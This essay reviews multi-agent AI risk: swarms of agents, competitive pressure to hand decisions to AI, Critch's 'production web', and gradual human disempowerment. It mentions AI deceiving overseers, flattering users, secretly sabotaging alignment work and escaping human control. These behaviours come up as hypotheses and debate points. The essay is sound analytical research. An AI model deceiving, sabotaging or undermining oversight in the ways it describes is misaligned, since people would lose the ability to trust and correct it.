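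In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down even if the flow starts smoothly. The equations can break down, according to the proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). A group of about 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, and company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Staff helped by giving different versions of the problem to different groups of agents and using another AI tool to pass the most useful ideas between them.

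OpenAI did not report how one agent or a smaller group would have done with the same computing power. Brown said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. He attributed most of the result to the model and less than 10% to multi-agent work.

Large groups of agents may mainly save time. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, 100 agents were well ahead of 10 or 30 after two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had longer. Economists often assume that the speed of a group of N workers is proportional to N^λ, where λ is 1 if the workers don't get in each other's way and lower if they do. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make ten such agents three to five times as fast as one.

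If those figures also held for the Navier–Stokes group, which is a big assumption, its 10,000 agents would have been 100 to 630 times as fast as one. A single agent would then have needed one to six years. That supports Brown's view that the model deserves most of the credit. But six years is too long to wait for many practical purposes, and OpenAI would presumably have replaced the model long before the agent finished.

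### Do stronger models weaken the hypothesis?

Stronger single models probably reduce the advantage of groups on any fixed set of tasks. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a benchmark. When Wang and colleagues switched to a stronger model, teams added little on the tasks that were easy for it. Sonnet 4.6 never finished one game alone, but Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now do well on the whole benchmark, so even that game is no longer a good example of a task that needs a group. The tasks that people routinely do are also a more or less fixed set. As single models get closer to doing all of them, a network has less opportunity to do so first.

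The group's advantage returns on harder tasks. In one task, Wang and colleagues had agents write a difficult mathematical proof in a form a computer can check. The best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100, and the best of ten teams scored 54.8. So groups might matter less for reaching AGI than for going beyond it.

Stronger models also make better group members. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while the facts known to only one agent each favoured the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so splitting up the information made even the best groups less accurate.

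The economic argument also has some support. At equal cost, teams running on a small, cheap model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks. But the agents in these teams were copies of one general model, whereas patchwork AGI depends on differences between specialists. None of these experiments tested a large, open network of agents from different makers.

If a group reaches general intelligence first, it seems more likely to consist of copies of one developer's best model than of narrow agents whose makers never planned the result. A developer can already run thousands of copies together, and each improvement to the model improves every copy. A patchwork of narrow agents would become more likely if developers kept their strongest models to themselves, as OpenAI did with the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof, and everyone else had to combine weaker ones.

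### Why testing the members is not enough

Suppose a task is to read a contract in Portuguese and work out the tax due on it. A translator who knows no tax law would score zero, and so would a tax lawyer who knows no Portuguese, but together they might manage easily. To predict their joint result from their separate scores, a tester would also need to know whether the translator could find the lawyer, pick out the right clauses and explain them clearly.

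Copies of one model can produce the same problem. Sonnet 4.6 failed to finish that puzzle game in 64 solo attempts, but five copies working together could finish it. Wang and colleagues, whose study also included a browser-security task, warn that tests of single agents may understate what teams can do.

A company that runs all the agents can feasibly test groups of them directly, but this is much harder in an open network. Twenty agents can form more than a million groups, and a new agent or orchestrator may join after the test. If the agents belong to different companies, no one may be responsible for testing them together. Tomašev and colleagues are more worried about unplanned networks than about modular systems that a developer builds on purpose, partly because an unplanned AGI might go unrecognised at first.

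Under one proposal, the main sign of general intelligence in a network would be that it routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Monitors would also track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do and how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities. A stable cluster of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information would be a further warning. This monitoring would be built into controlled markets where agents trade services.

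To see any of this, someone would need records of agents' interactions across many companies, and a busy cluster might only be an online shop and its payment system. The main sign also needs a time limit, because a single agent might do in six years what a group did in four days, so "alone" would have to mean alone with the same budget. Park and colleagues could arrange that comparison for a puzzle game, but it would be far harder for a network that does many kinds of work and changes from day to day.

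## Can competition cause a catastrophe when every AI system obeys its operator?

A group of AI systems could be dangerous even if it had no ability that its members lack. Each system might do exactly what its operator wanted, yet competition between operators could lead to a result that none of them wanted.

Suppose ten firms share a market, and each must choose whether to hand another decision to AI, such as how to set its prices. Doing so raises a firm's payoff by 1, because the AI is faster and cheaper than the firm's managers. But each handover also lowers every firm's payoff by 0.2, perhaps because regulators find the market harder to follow or fewer people keep the skills to step in when something goes wrong.

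Whatever the other nine do, a firm that hands over gains 1 and loses 0.2 through its own handover, so it is 0.8 better off. All ten therefore hand over, and each ends at

1 − (10 × 0.2) = −1

If none of the ten firms had handed over, each would have stayed at 0. A firm that held back alone wouldn't help itself, since it would end at −1.8 and the other nine at −0.8.

These numbers stay the same even if the AI is perfectly obedient. Each system decides as its firm would like, and the firms still end at −1. But if the 0.2 loss came from AI systems ignoring instructions, obedience would remove it. The trap therefore remains only if handing over decisions causes a loss even when the AI does its job well.

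A binding agreement not to hand over would bring all ten firms back to 0, and a smaller group can also benefit from signing one. Each member gives up 1 by holding back and saves 0.2 for every member, so the members do better than with no agreement if there are at least six of them. But with exactly six, the members would end at −0.8 and the four outsiders at +0.2, so every firm would rather be an outsider.

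A tax on handovers doesn't require anyone to sign an agreement. Any tax above 0.8 makes these handovers unprofitable. A tax of 1.8, which is the harm that one handover does to the other nine firms, would also still allow the handovers worth having, which are those where the firm gains more than the total harm of 2. For example, a firm that gained 3 from a handover would still be 1 better off after paying the tax and bearing its own 0.2 share of the harm.

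If the firms face the same choice many times, they might all hold back without an outside enforcer. Each could keep making its own decisions until one firm hands them over, and then all would do the same from the next round on. The first firm to hand over would gain 0.8 once and lose 1 in each later round. But this deters a firm only if the others would notice, and it is hard to see from outside who makes a firm's decisions.

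### The production web

Andrew Critch describes a broader class of such situations, which he calls robust agent-agnostic processes. These reach the same result whichever agents carry them out. His example is a group walking to a restaurant, which is robust because someone who wanders off will usually catch up, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who walks in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, may explain a failure better than the behaviour of particular firms.

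Critch's main illustration is the "production web", a story he told in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* and retold with Stuart Russell in *TASRA*. It begins with software that recommends business decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly, so they let it. This is reasonable for each company, and soon companies have little choice, because those that keep human managers can't match their competitors' prices. Most people benefit at first. In *TASRA*, goods get cheaper, the average quality of life rises in almost every country, and some workers who lose their jobs get enough severance pay to retire.

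Automated companies then find that they can close deals faster with each other, so they prefer each other as partners. This is also reasonable for each company. But eventually a group of companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply everything the group needs. The group no longer needs people as workers or suppliers, although no company intended this.

Oversight also weakens. In the 2021 version, the companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow for them, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Legal cases are also hard to bring, because consumer welfare guides antitrust policy and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods.

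By the time people are sure the companies are a threat, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Even the best ending in *TASRA*, an orchestrated shutdown, brings decades of hardship and possibly famine.

In this story, a board loses control of its company when it can no longer check the company's decisions, and humanity later loses control of the web of companies when it can't shut them down without going hungry. In between, people could still act together, but Critch and Russell describe a change so gradual that it is difficult to organise a response.

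Critch wrote several versions to show that the details matter little. In one, companies automate engineering before management. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand regular reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more business, so stricter countries have to relax their rules or fall behind. The fastest version takes little more than a year. In each version, competitive pressure keeps automation going because other companies replace any company that slows down. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down a particular company may not be enough.

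Critch applies the same idea to war. Suppose two countries each promise to destroy the other if they detect an attack, and one country's detector malfunctions. The result may be the same whether a machine launches the weapons or a person does under standing orders. More reliable detectors would make this war less likely, and so would less distrust between the countries. He adds that some agent-agnostic processes are good, such as a well-designed market in which companies compete to provide better regulation.

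One reader who greatly admired the post still thought it assumed too efficient an economy. Large companies can survive for a long time without making the most efficient choice, and customers may object to automation. These frictions would slow the process and give people more time to respond, but they don't remove the incentive.

### Selection without a decision

Competition can also remove the firms that refuse to hand over, even if none of them changes its policy. Suppose five of the ten firms refuse on principle. They end at −1, while the five that hand over end at 0. If the firms with the worst results close and new firms copy the survivors, the firms that refuse will disappear.

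Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made a general version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that competition between companies and between militaries would favour AI systems that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. Natural selection requires that systems vary, that later systems partly resemble earlier ones, and that their differences affect how widely they spread. AI arguably meets all three conditions. Developers release many models and build new ones from what worked before, and customers abandon models that fall behind.

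These conditions imply only that selection will favour some traits over others. Selection will remove restraints only if they are also costly and governments and customers don't punish their removal enough to cancel the saving.

The main objection to comparing AI development to natural selection is that it looks more like breeding. People chose which dogs to breed, and mostly got friendly animals. Developers also change their models on purpose, and customers usually want systems that obey them. I think this is a good reason to doubt that selection will produce selfish AI by default. But developers, like breeders, can only select for what they can observe, and a deceptive system might look obedient.

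Selecting for obedience is a weaker answer to the ten-firm problem, because an obedient system serves its buyer. AI Impacts gives the example of companies using AI to look for pesticides. Competition would favour pesticides that work better, but also those whose harms are harder to trace to the company. An AI that found such a pesticide might be perfectly obedient.

### Harm with nobody in charge

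It is hard to decide whom to blame for the production web. Critch and Russell organised *TASRA* around accountability partly to include such cases. Their classification is a decision tree, modelled on the fault trees that safety engineers use to cover every way a system might fail. The first question is whether one unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, the harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility".

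If there is such a group, the harm falls into one of five more types, depending on what the group expected and intended. The technology's effects may have been bigger than its creators expected, or worse. The creators may have knowingly accepted the harm as a side effect. Or they may have wanted to cause harm, either as criminals or on behalf of a state. All five types assume a creator with identifiable intentions. Critch and Russell criticise Roman Yampolskiy's earlier taxonomy for relying on the same assumption throughout, since several systems built for different purposes may have no common intention behind them.

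Their other Type 1 story is smaller and closer to the present. Scientists release an algorithm that answers questions about people from public information. Employers use it to predict whether an applicant will be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders struggle to find work, and some of them steal to meet basic needs. The police also use the algorithm, which directs them towards the unemployed. News of the arrests then becomes evidence for the next round of predictions. The algorithm gives each user the prediction they asked for, and their combined use of it helps make the predictions come true.

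The boundary of Type 1 isn't very sharp. The scientists in that story look like a unified group of creators, so one could also classify the harm as worse than its creators expected. A lack of accountability also doesn't show that every AI system obeyed its operator. In the production web, the companies' objectives are opaque, and Critch and Russell describe those objectives as misaligned with humanity's long-term well-being.

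### Is it misalignment after all?

The main objection in the comments on Critch's post was that the AI systems in the story were misaligned in the ordinary sense. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argued that they didn't serve their own users and owners. Paul Christiano added that a company aligned with its shareholders would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. He argued that competition might explain how much the company produced and reinvested, but not why its shareholders stopped benefiting. If food and oxygen were running out, an aligned AI should work as hard to secure them as the other systems worked to build factories. He also asked why an automated chief executive wouldn't simply explain the situation to its board.

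Critch replied that the board would already have told the automated chief executive not to. In his scenario, the AI at first meets regularly with the board to check that its decisions are what the members want. These meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The AI might warn that its decisions will become less faithful to the board's wishes, but the board tells it to carry on. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, perhaps partly because of antitrust law. Critch saw this AI as highly aligned because it was following instructions to go faster.

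Christiano thought that an AI that keeps its users happy with each decision while drifting further from what they really want was clearly misaligned, and a standard example of the problem that alignment research is meant to solve. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He warned against treating a number very close to 1 as exactly 1, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

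Critch and Christiano were partly disagreeing about what "aligned" means. Critch's automated chief executive obeys its board, whereas Christiano expected an aligned AI to look after the board members' real interests as well. If the AIs only obey, the ten firms stay at −1. An AI that looks after its owners' interests might at least try to get them out of that outcome.

Another commenter questioned whether companies serve their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by polluting the place where its shareholders live, or by ruining a competitor in which they also own shares, so an AI that faithfully maximised the share price might leave the shareholders worse off. This would help explain how the benefits disappear, but Christiano could still call it a failure to give the AI the right goal.

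Christiano's other main argument was that a small part of a rapidly growing economy could give everyone a good life, and that competition would only slowly favour those who reinvest everything. He estimated that if the average saver saves 99% of their income and one person saves only 95%, that person's share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the share falls by only about a third, which strengthens his point.) He thought competition was more likely to cause harm through war or insecure property rights, in which case people should think about treaties.

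Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but thought that neglecting them could be a significant advantage early on. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. Within one of them, a group that cares mainly about efficiency and power gains influence, and the other culture copies this change to keep up. The production-maximising groups in the two cultures then cooperate more easily than the cultures themselves do, because production is a simpler goal to bargain over than human values.

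Christiano didn't see why those groups would cooperate so well, since an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would lose ground to one that sold them. Critch answered that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. He gave no worked example of how such deals would exclude everyone else, but planned to return to the confusion in another post. Christiano's objection seems stronger on this point, because the story needs an explanation of why production is easier to bargain over than survival.

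Critch and Christiano also disagreed about research priorities. Critch expected technology companies to work on alignment anyway, so he thought an additional researcher could do more good by studying how companies and countries might bargain. Christiano replied that few people were then working on alignment, and that commercial incentives might not be enough because many customers would be reasonably happy with misaligned systems like those in the story.

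Their positions overlapped more than this suggests. Christiano accepted that the ability to coordinate was a critical factor in almost any story about existential risk. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, thought the disaster depended on both poor alignment and poor coordination, and would no longer be very plausible if people greatly improved either alignment or coordination. Critch agreed with Shah.

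### Would aligned AI find a way out?

The answer depends on whether aligned AI would help its users recognize that their competition was heading for catastrophe and negotiate a way out. Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought it probably would. A few governments control most of the world's economic and military power, and they have regulated companies and invaded countries over much less than the threat of extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell these governments' leaders that continuing to compete would kill them too. The governments are few enough to strike a deal, and rich enough to give up a lot and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman acknowledged that this could change if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers before anyone stopped them.

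Critch was less confident. In that discussion, he gave at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would this century give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He gave at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He expected reasonably effective alignment to remove most of the danger.

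Another commenter described a war in which the AI systems mean well but give bad advice. Leaders let them handle a military crisis, and the systems commit to automatic retaliation because they believe it will deter the enemy. Shulman objected that systems capable enough to be given so much power should also be able to forecast the danger. The commenter answered that leaders might place too much trust in systems that had performed well at other things. This kind of disaster could happen even with good intentions on every side, but only if the AI were much worse at judging conflict than its users think.

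The ten firms could all know the numbers and still hand over, because knowing them doesn't change what each firm gains by acting alone. *TASRA* gives the fossil fuel industry as a real example of something people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulation. An honest AI adviser would help an oil company's owners only if they wanted a way out, and many might prefer the profits.

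AI could make bargaining easier, though. Kosoy suggested that even an AI with no particular talent for cooperation could help design one that was good at it, provided that each AI was aligned with its own user. Another commenter asked why several automated chief executives wouldn't each warn their boards and then negotiate with one another. AI Impacts notes that better information about who is ahead can also discourage an arms race, since a competitor that is sure to lose has less reason to compete. But even a good proposal needs a way to check that the others are complying and someone to enforce it. A government could enforce an agreement between companies, but governments have no comparable authority above them.

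Another comparison from the comments helps show when bargaining might work. Nuclear powers have so far avoided destroying one another, but countries have done much less than they should about climate change. In a nuclear war, the decision-makers would probably die within days. The harm from climate change is spread over many years and people, and each country would like the others to pay for reducing it.

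The production web resembles climate change for most of its course and nuclear war only at the end. Boards and governments with honest and capable AI advisers seem unlikely to keep going until their own oxygen ran out. But they would have to act before they depended on the companies for food, when each further handover would still look profitable. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step, may be even harder to prevent by bargaining, because it can happen without an emergency that forces anyone to negotiate.

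## Could humanity lose control gradually, without an AI takeover?

The idea of gradual disempowerment comes from a January 2025 paper of that name by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that institutions serve people partly because institutions can't run without them. A company needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a newspaper needs writers and readers. AI could remove most of these needs just by doing one job after another better or more cheaply than people, even if no AI seeks power and there is no sudden jump in AI's abilities.

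The production web is one way humanity could gradually lose control of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture and the state, and think that losing influence in one area makes it harder to correct problems in the others.

### The economy, culture and the state

People have influence in the economy as workers and as customers. Nurses who think a hospital's new rota is dangerous can refuse to work it, and the hospital has to listen because it can't treat patients without them. If AI could do their jobs, the hospital could ignore them. They would also have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what they want. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), a survey of ways to share the gains from AI, cites several studies that predict a steep fall in labour's share of income once AI can do every valuable task better than people.

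Wages might still rise for a while. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, labour's share of income is above the level at which wages would be highest. A technology that lowered this share would therefore raise wages, so people could lose economic influence during years in which they felt better off.

Beliefs that keep people from working tend to die out, because people who hold them struggle to survive. If a movement told its followers to stop farming, for example, they would starve. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI, agrees that such beliefs could survive in an economy without human labour. He thinks this is one of the best points in the argument for gradual disempowerment, though he rejects much of that argument. AI might also write most of the news and fiction and keep many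 people company, which would give it a large influence over what people want.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and this limits what rulers can do. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and a clerk may leak an illegal order. If AI replaced soldiers and clerks, rulers would face less of this resistance. Elections could continue while AI advised politicians on which laws to pass, drafted the laws and carried them out.

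Problems in one part of society normally bring a response from another. If companies mistreat their workers, newspapers report it and parliament changes the law. If a government becomes corrupt, workers can strike until it falls. Kulveit and colleagues expect these checks to weaken together. Companies that no longer need workers can still pay for lobbying, and a government that depends on those companies has little reason to restrain them. In a comment on Davidson's post, one of the paper's authors wrote that he worried most about the spread of the belief that people should hand over as much power to AI as possible, as quickly as possible.

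Davidson asked why the three areas wouldn't instead keep each other in good condition, since they start out fairly well. Connections between them could spread either improvement or decline, so the argument needs a cause that pushes all three toward decline. Cheap AI labour could plausibly do this, because it reduces the need for people in all three.

### When revenue moves from wages to AI

A tax example illustrates the argument. A hypothetical country taxes wages at 40% and income from capital, such as profits and rent, at 20%, and has no other taxes. The revenue figures in the table below are percentages of national income, except in the last column.

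| Wages as a share of national income | Revenue from wages | Revenue from capital | Total revenue | Part of revenue that comes from wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24 | 8 | 32 | 75% |
| 55% | 22 | 9 | 31 | 71% |
| 10% | 4 | 18 | 22 | 18% |

For each point of income that moves from wages to capital, the government loses the difference between the two tax rates, or 0.2 points. A five-point shift therefore costs it one point.

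In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) built a much fuller model of this kind for the European Union. In their main scenario, the share of tasks done by machines rises by 5 percentage points in private companies and 2.5 points in public services. Each newly automated task initially costs 20% less. Output grows by 12%, yet the deficit rises by nearly 1% of output if health care, education and other services expand in line with demand. Almost all the increase comes from the shift towards capital, which is taxed more lightly than labour. If governments held services fixed, the deficit would fall by 1.5% of output.

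AI would not necessarily bankrupt the state. Even in the last row of the table, the government could collect its original 32% by raising its tax on capital to about 31%. But its revenue would depend on different people. A general strike would cut off three-quarters of the revenue in the first row, along with most of the profits behind the rest, but less than a fifth in the last row if AI could keep working without the strikers. A few AI companies, however, could threaten to move their data centres abroad. Countries without their own AI companies might be in an even weaker position. Bastani and colleagues find that if foreign investors supply the extra capital, the deficit rises even with services held fixed, because income paid abroad escapes some taxes.

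Citizens could still vote, and a party that promised to tax capital more heavily could still win. To keep the promise, it would need officials to enforce the tax and companies to pay it. If either refused, voters could no longer bring the country to a halt by going on strike.

Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state that lives mainly on something other than its citizens' work, usually oil. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, argues that governments living on taxes from AI would lose their reason to look after citizens, as it claims rentier states already have. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a similar argument from Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay *The Intelligence Curse*, that people would lose the leverage they get from being essential to creating wealth. *Position* overstates its case by describing most citizens of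 Saudi Arabia and Oman as desperately poor. Saudi Arabia is a better example of a state that gives its citizens a good deal of money but very little say in how they are governed.

Norway is the usual counterexample. *Resolving the automation paradox* points out that Norway is a democracy and puts its oil profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax on their wages. Its experience suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall, but it is much weaker evidence that they would survive if the economy no longer needed their citizens' work.

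The link between taxes and political influence is also fairly weak today. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that the people with the most influence are probably not paying their fair share of tax. If that is right, ordinary voters' power can't come mainly from the taxes they pay. This weakens the tax version of the argument, but it also gives reason to doubt how well votes alone restrain the rich.

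### Slow damage and sudden collapse

Gradual disempowerment could happen smoothly, while the economy and basic services keep working. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different slow process, the accumulative hypothesis, in which a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The paper contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which existential risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing control.

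She treats the world as a system of connected parts and concentrates on the economy, politics and the military. In her argument, many different AI systems first do local damage, which then spreads from one part to another, and different kinds of damage make each other worse. As the damage builds up, society gets worse at repairing itself, so each new shock does more harm than the last. In the decisive case, by contrast, a single AI causes the disruption and has enough reach to affect everything quickly.

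Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

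She describes a critical threshold as the point at which a small disturbance can cause a rapid change in the whole system, and compares it to a glass shattering under increasing pressure. She doesn't give a value for the threshold, but suggests that people could set one using risk assessments, past trends, expert opinion and regular monitoring. This seems to confuse the point at which a system breaks with a safety limit that people choose, such as the weight limit posted on a bridge. The accumulative hypothesis needs an actual breaking point, and regulators would need to know roughly where it was before they could choose a sensible limit.

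The scenario also makes it hard to tell how much the slow damage matters, because an attack that blacked out three continents might be catastrophic for a healthy society too. A better illustration would be a shock that today's society would survive but a weakened one would not.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, argues that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh both leave out opposition. He says their accounts include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back. He expects people to organise against AI and countries to adopt it at different speeds. He also thinks serious conflict might begin before the most advanced systems exist, because people expect them. He calls such a break a social singularity.

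Jedlička's description is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh. In her scenario, citizens do resist surveillance, although their resistance only leads the government to watch them more closely. She also allows for local recoveries. But he is right that it would be unusual for a society to slide into disaster without a serious fight. Resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a safe outcome. A movement against AI might win new protections, or it might frighten a government into automating its police sooner.

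### Would owners and voters protect themselves?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Someone will also have to receive the profits from automation, so governments could redistribute them. Davidson adds that people would still own capital. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the human owners of capital, and aligned AI could invest it for them. Governments could heavily tax any wages that AI systems did earn.

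Davidson accepts that many people might lose nearly all their power, but he doubts that everyone would if researchers had solved alignment. Like Shulman, he expects truthful AI advisers to warn the few dozen people who run the main countries and AI companies. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

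Kulveit replied that owning something or holding office can become a formality. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has almost no say in how much tax it collects or how the government spends the money. Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI would obey. If it served the state as a whole, officials might end up approving decisions that they no longer made. If it served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals.

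Another commenter objected to the example of the King, because the English and French monarchies did not lose their power gradually and quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and James II was deposed. The objection is fair, and it suggests that people with power usually notice when they are losing it, although these three kings noticed and fought back without success.

The two sides also disagreed about how safe it is to live on property instead of wages. Davidson argued that property already depends entirely on the state's protection. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf said that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but pensioners who lose their pensions might starve. If everyone lived like the pensioners, one bad government could do much more lasting damage.

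Davidson's objection is strongest against the claim that no human would keep any power. It gives less support to the single-system view. He finds one version of gradual loss of control fairly convincing, in which a small elite never plans to seize power but lets market forces take away everyone else's power. Every AI could obey its operator while this happened, so making AI obedient would not prevent it.

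### Does the argument depend on a hidden alignment failure?

Davidson thinks the most distinctive form of gradual disempowerment needs AI that is partly misaligned, meaning it doesn't seek power but doesn't fully serve people's interests either. He doubts this condition would last, because developers could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment for years. Those systems would either make progress, leading to better-aligned AI that speeds up the work, or perhaps secretly sabotage it, which would be the familiar threat from power-seeking AI.

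Davidson then tried to build the best case against his own view. In his scenario, there are about 20 leading AI developers and hundreds of companies that sell products built on their models. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so blunt advice becomes harder to buy. Governments also want AI that justifies what they are already doing. Some leaders see the danger and propose an agreement between two countries, but neither country will let the other's AI inspect its systems, for fear that the AI would pass on secrets. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely.

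Some evidence suggests that people do like AI of this kind. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases in which the AI could leave someone with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. In one pattern, people asked Claude to write their romantic messages, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges, and apparently sent them with few or no changes. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms.

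Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases together became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why, but one possible reason is a change in the kind of user who leaves ratings.

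These results concern individuals. They suggest why companies might sell AI that people later regret relying on, but they don't show whether a parliament or a company has become harder for people to control. Sharma and colleagues suggest one possible connection. People will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win even when their work reflects people's values less well, the economy could drift away from what people want while humans still hold the jobs.

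Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means, as it was between Critch and Christiano. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI does what its developer wants and copes tolerably well when those wants conflict. If "aligned" meant doing what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he would agree that alignment solves the problem. Davidson thinks even the weaker kind of alignment would leave him much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

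### Would there be time to respond?

Davidson argues that researchers will understand gradual disempowerment much better once it has begun, and will have powerful AI to help them. Attempts at a takeover or a coup might leave people no chance to learn from them, so he would work on those first.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives reasons to be cautious about waiting, because some problems arrive before the AI that could help solve them, and some solutions, such as agreements to share power, may only be possible early on. A gradual loss of control could also be fast by political standards. At the tenfold pace that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a parliament elected for four years would face about 40 years' worth of change.

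People may also see the problem and still prefer to carry on. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagined leaders accepting a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI acts without restriction afterwards. Those who refused might fall behind in the meantime and have nothing left to protect. Leaders could accept this bargain while understanding its consequences if they cared much more about the next century than about what follows.

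### Is the outcome existential?

Societies have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh responds to this objection that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent. The pandemic is an awkward example of permanent collapse, since most economies recovered within a few years.

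Gradual disempowerment is more likely to be permanent, because people would have lost the means of reversing it. It might also kill people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a pathway in which AI displaces workers until people can't afford what they need to survive. But the outcome could be existential without anyone dying. Davidson imagines people living on while AI takes more than 99% of the world's resources for purposes that no human values. That would drastically reduce humanity's prospects, even if everyone alive were comfortable.

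Davidson also argues that handing over control could be good. Aligned AI might be less selfish and more competent than human rulers, in which case refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake. Losing control would therefore not necessarily ruin humanity's prospects, but if the handover were permanent, people could not remove an AI that governed badly.

### What would count against the thesis?

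Davidson and Kulveit et al. both expect labour's share of income to fall but disagree about what would follow, so a fall alone would not show that Kulveit et al. are right. The clearest evidence against gradual disempowerment would be a country where wages had become a small part of income, but voters who owned no capital could still get benefits raised as the economy grew, or make a company take a decision back from its AI.

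No country is close to that point. Even in Bastani and colleagues' main scenario, only a few more percent of tasks are automated, and they model budgets and don't predict how governments will respond. For now, the tests have to be smaller. Researchers could follow banks or welfare offices as they automate, and check whether it becomes harder for customers, boards and regulators to overturn a decision. Automated offices might be easier to correct, because they keep better records and have no staff with careers to protect. That would be evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' view. It would also count against their view if job losses in a country quickly led to higher taxes on capital and tighter rules for AI, since politics would then be correcting the economy, as Jedlička expects.

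These tests would be more convincing if supporters of the thesis stated in advance how far labour's share must fall before voters lose influence. Otherwise, they could dismiss any counterexample by saying that the government still listened to its citizens only because it had not automated enough yet.

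## Can a group of well-behaved AI agents behave badly?

Researchers can put a few dozen AI agents together and observe how they behave, though nobody can run an experiment on a whole economy to see whether people lose control of it. In their 2025 taxonomy for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Lewis Hammond and his co-authors classify the failures of such groups by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

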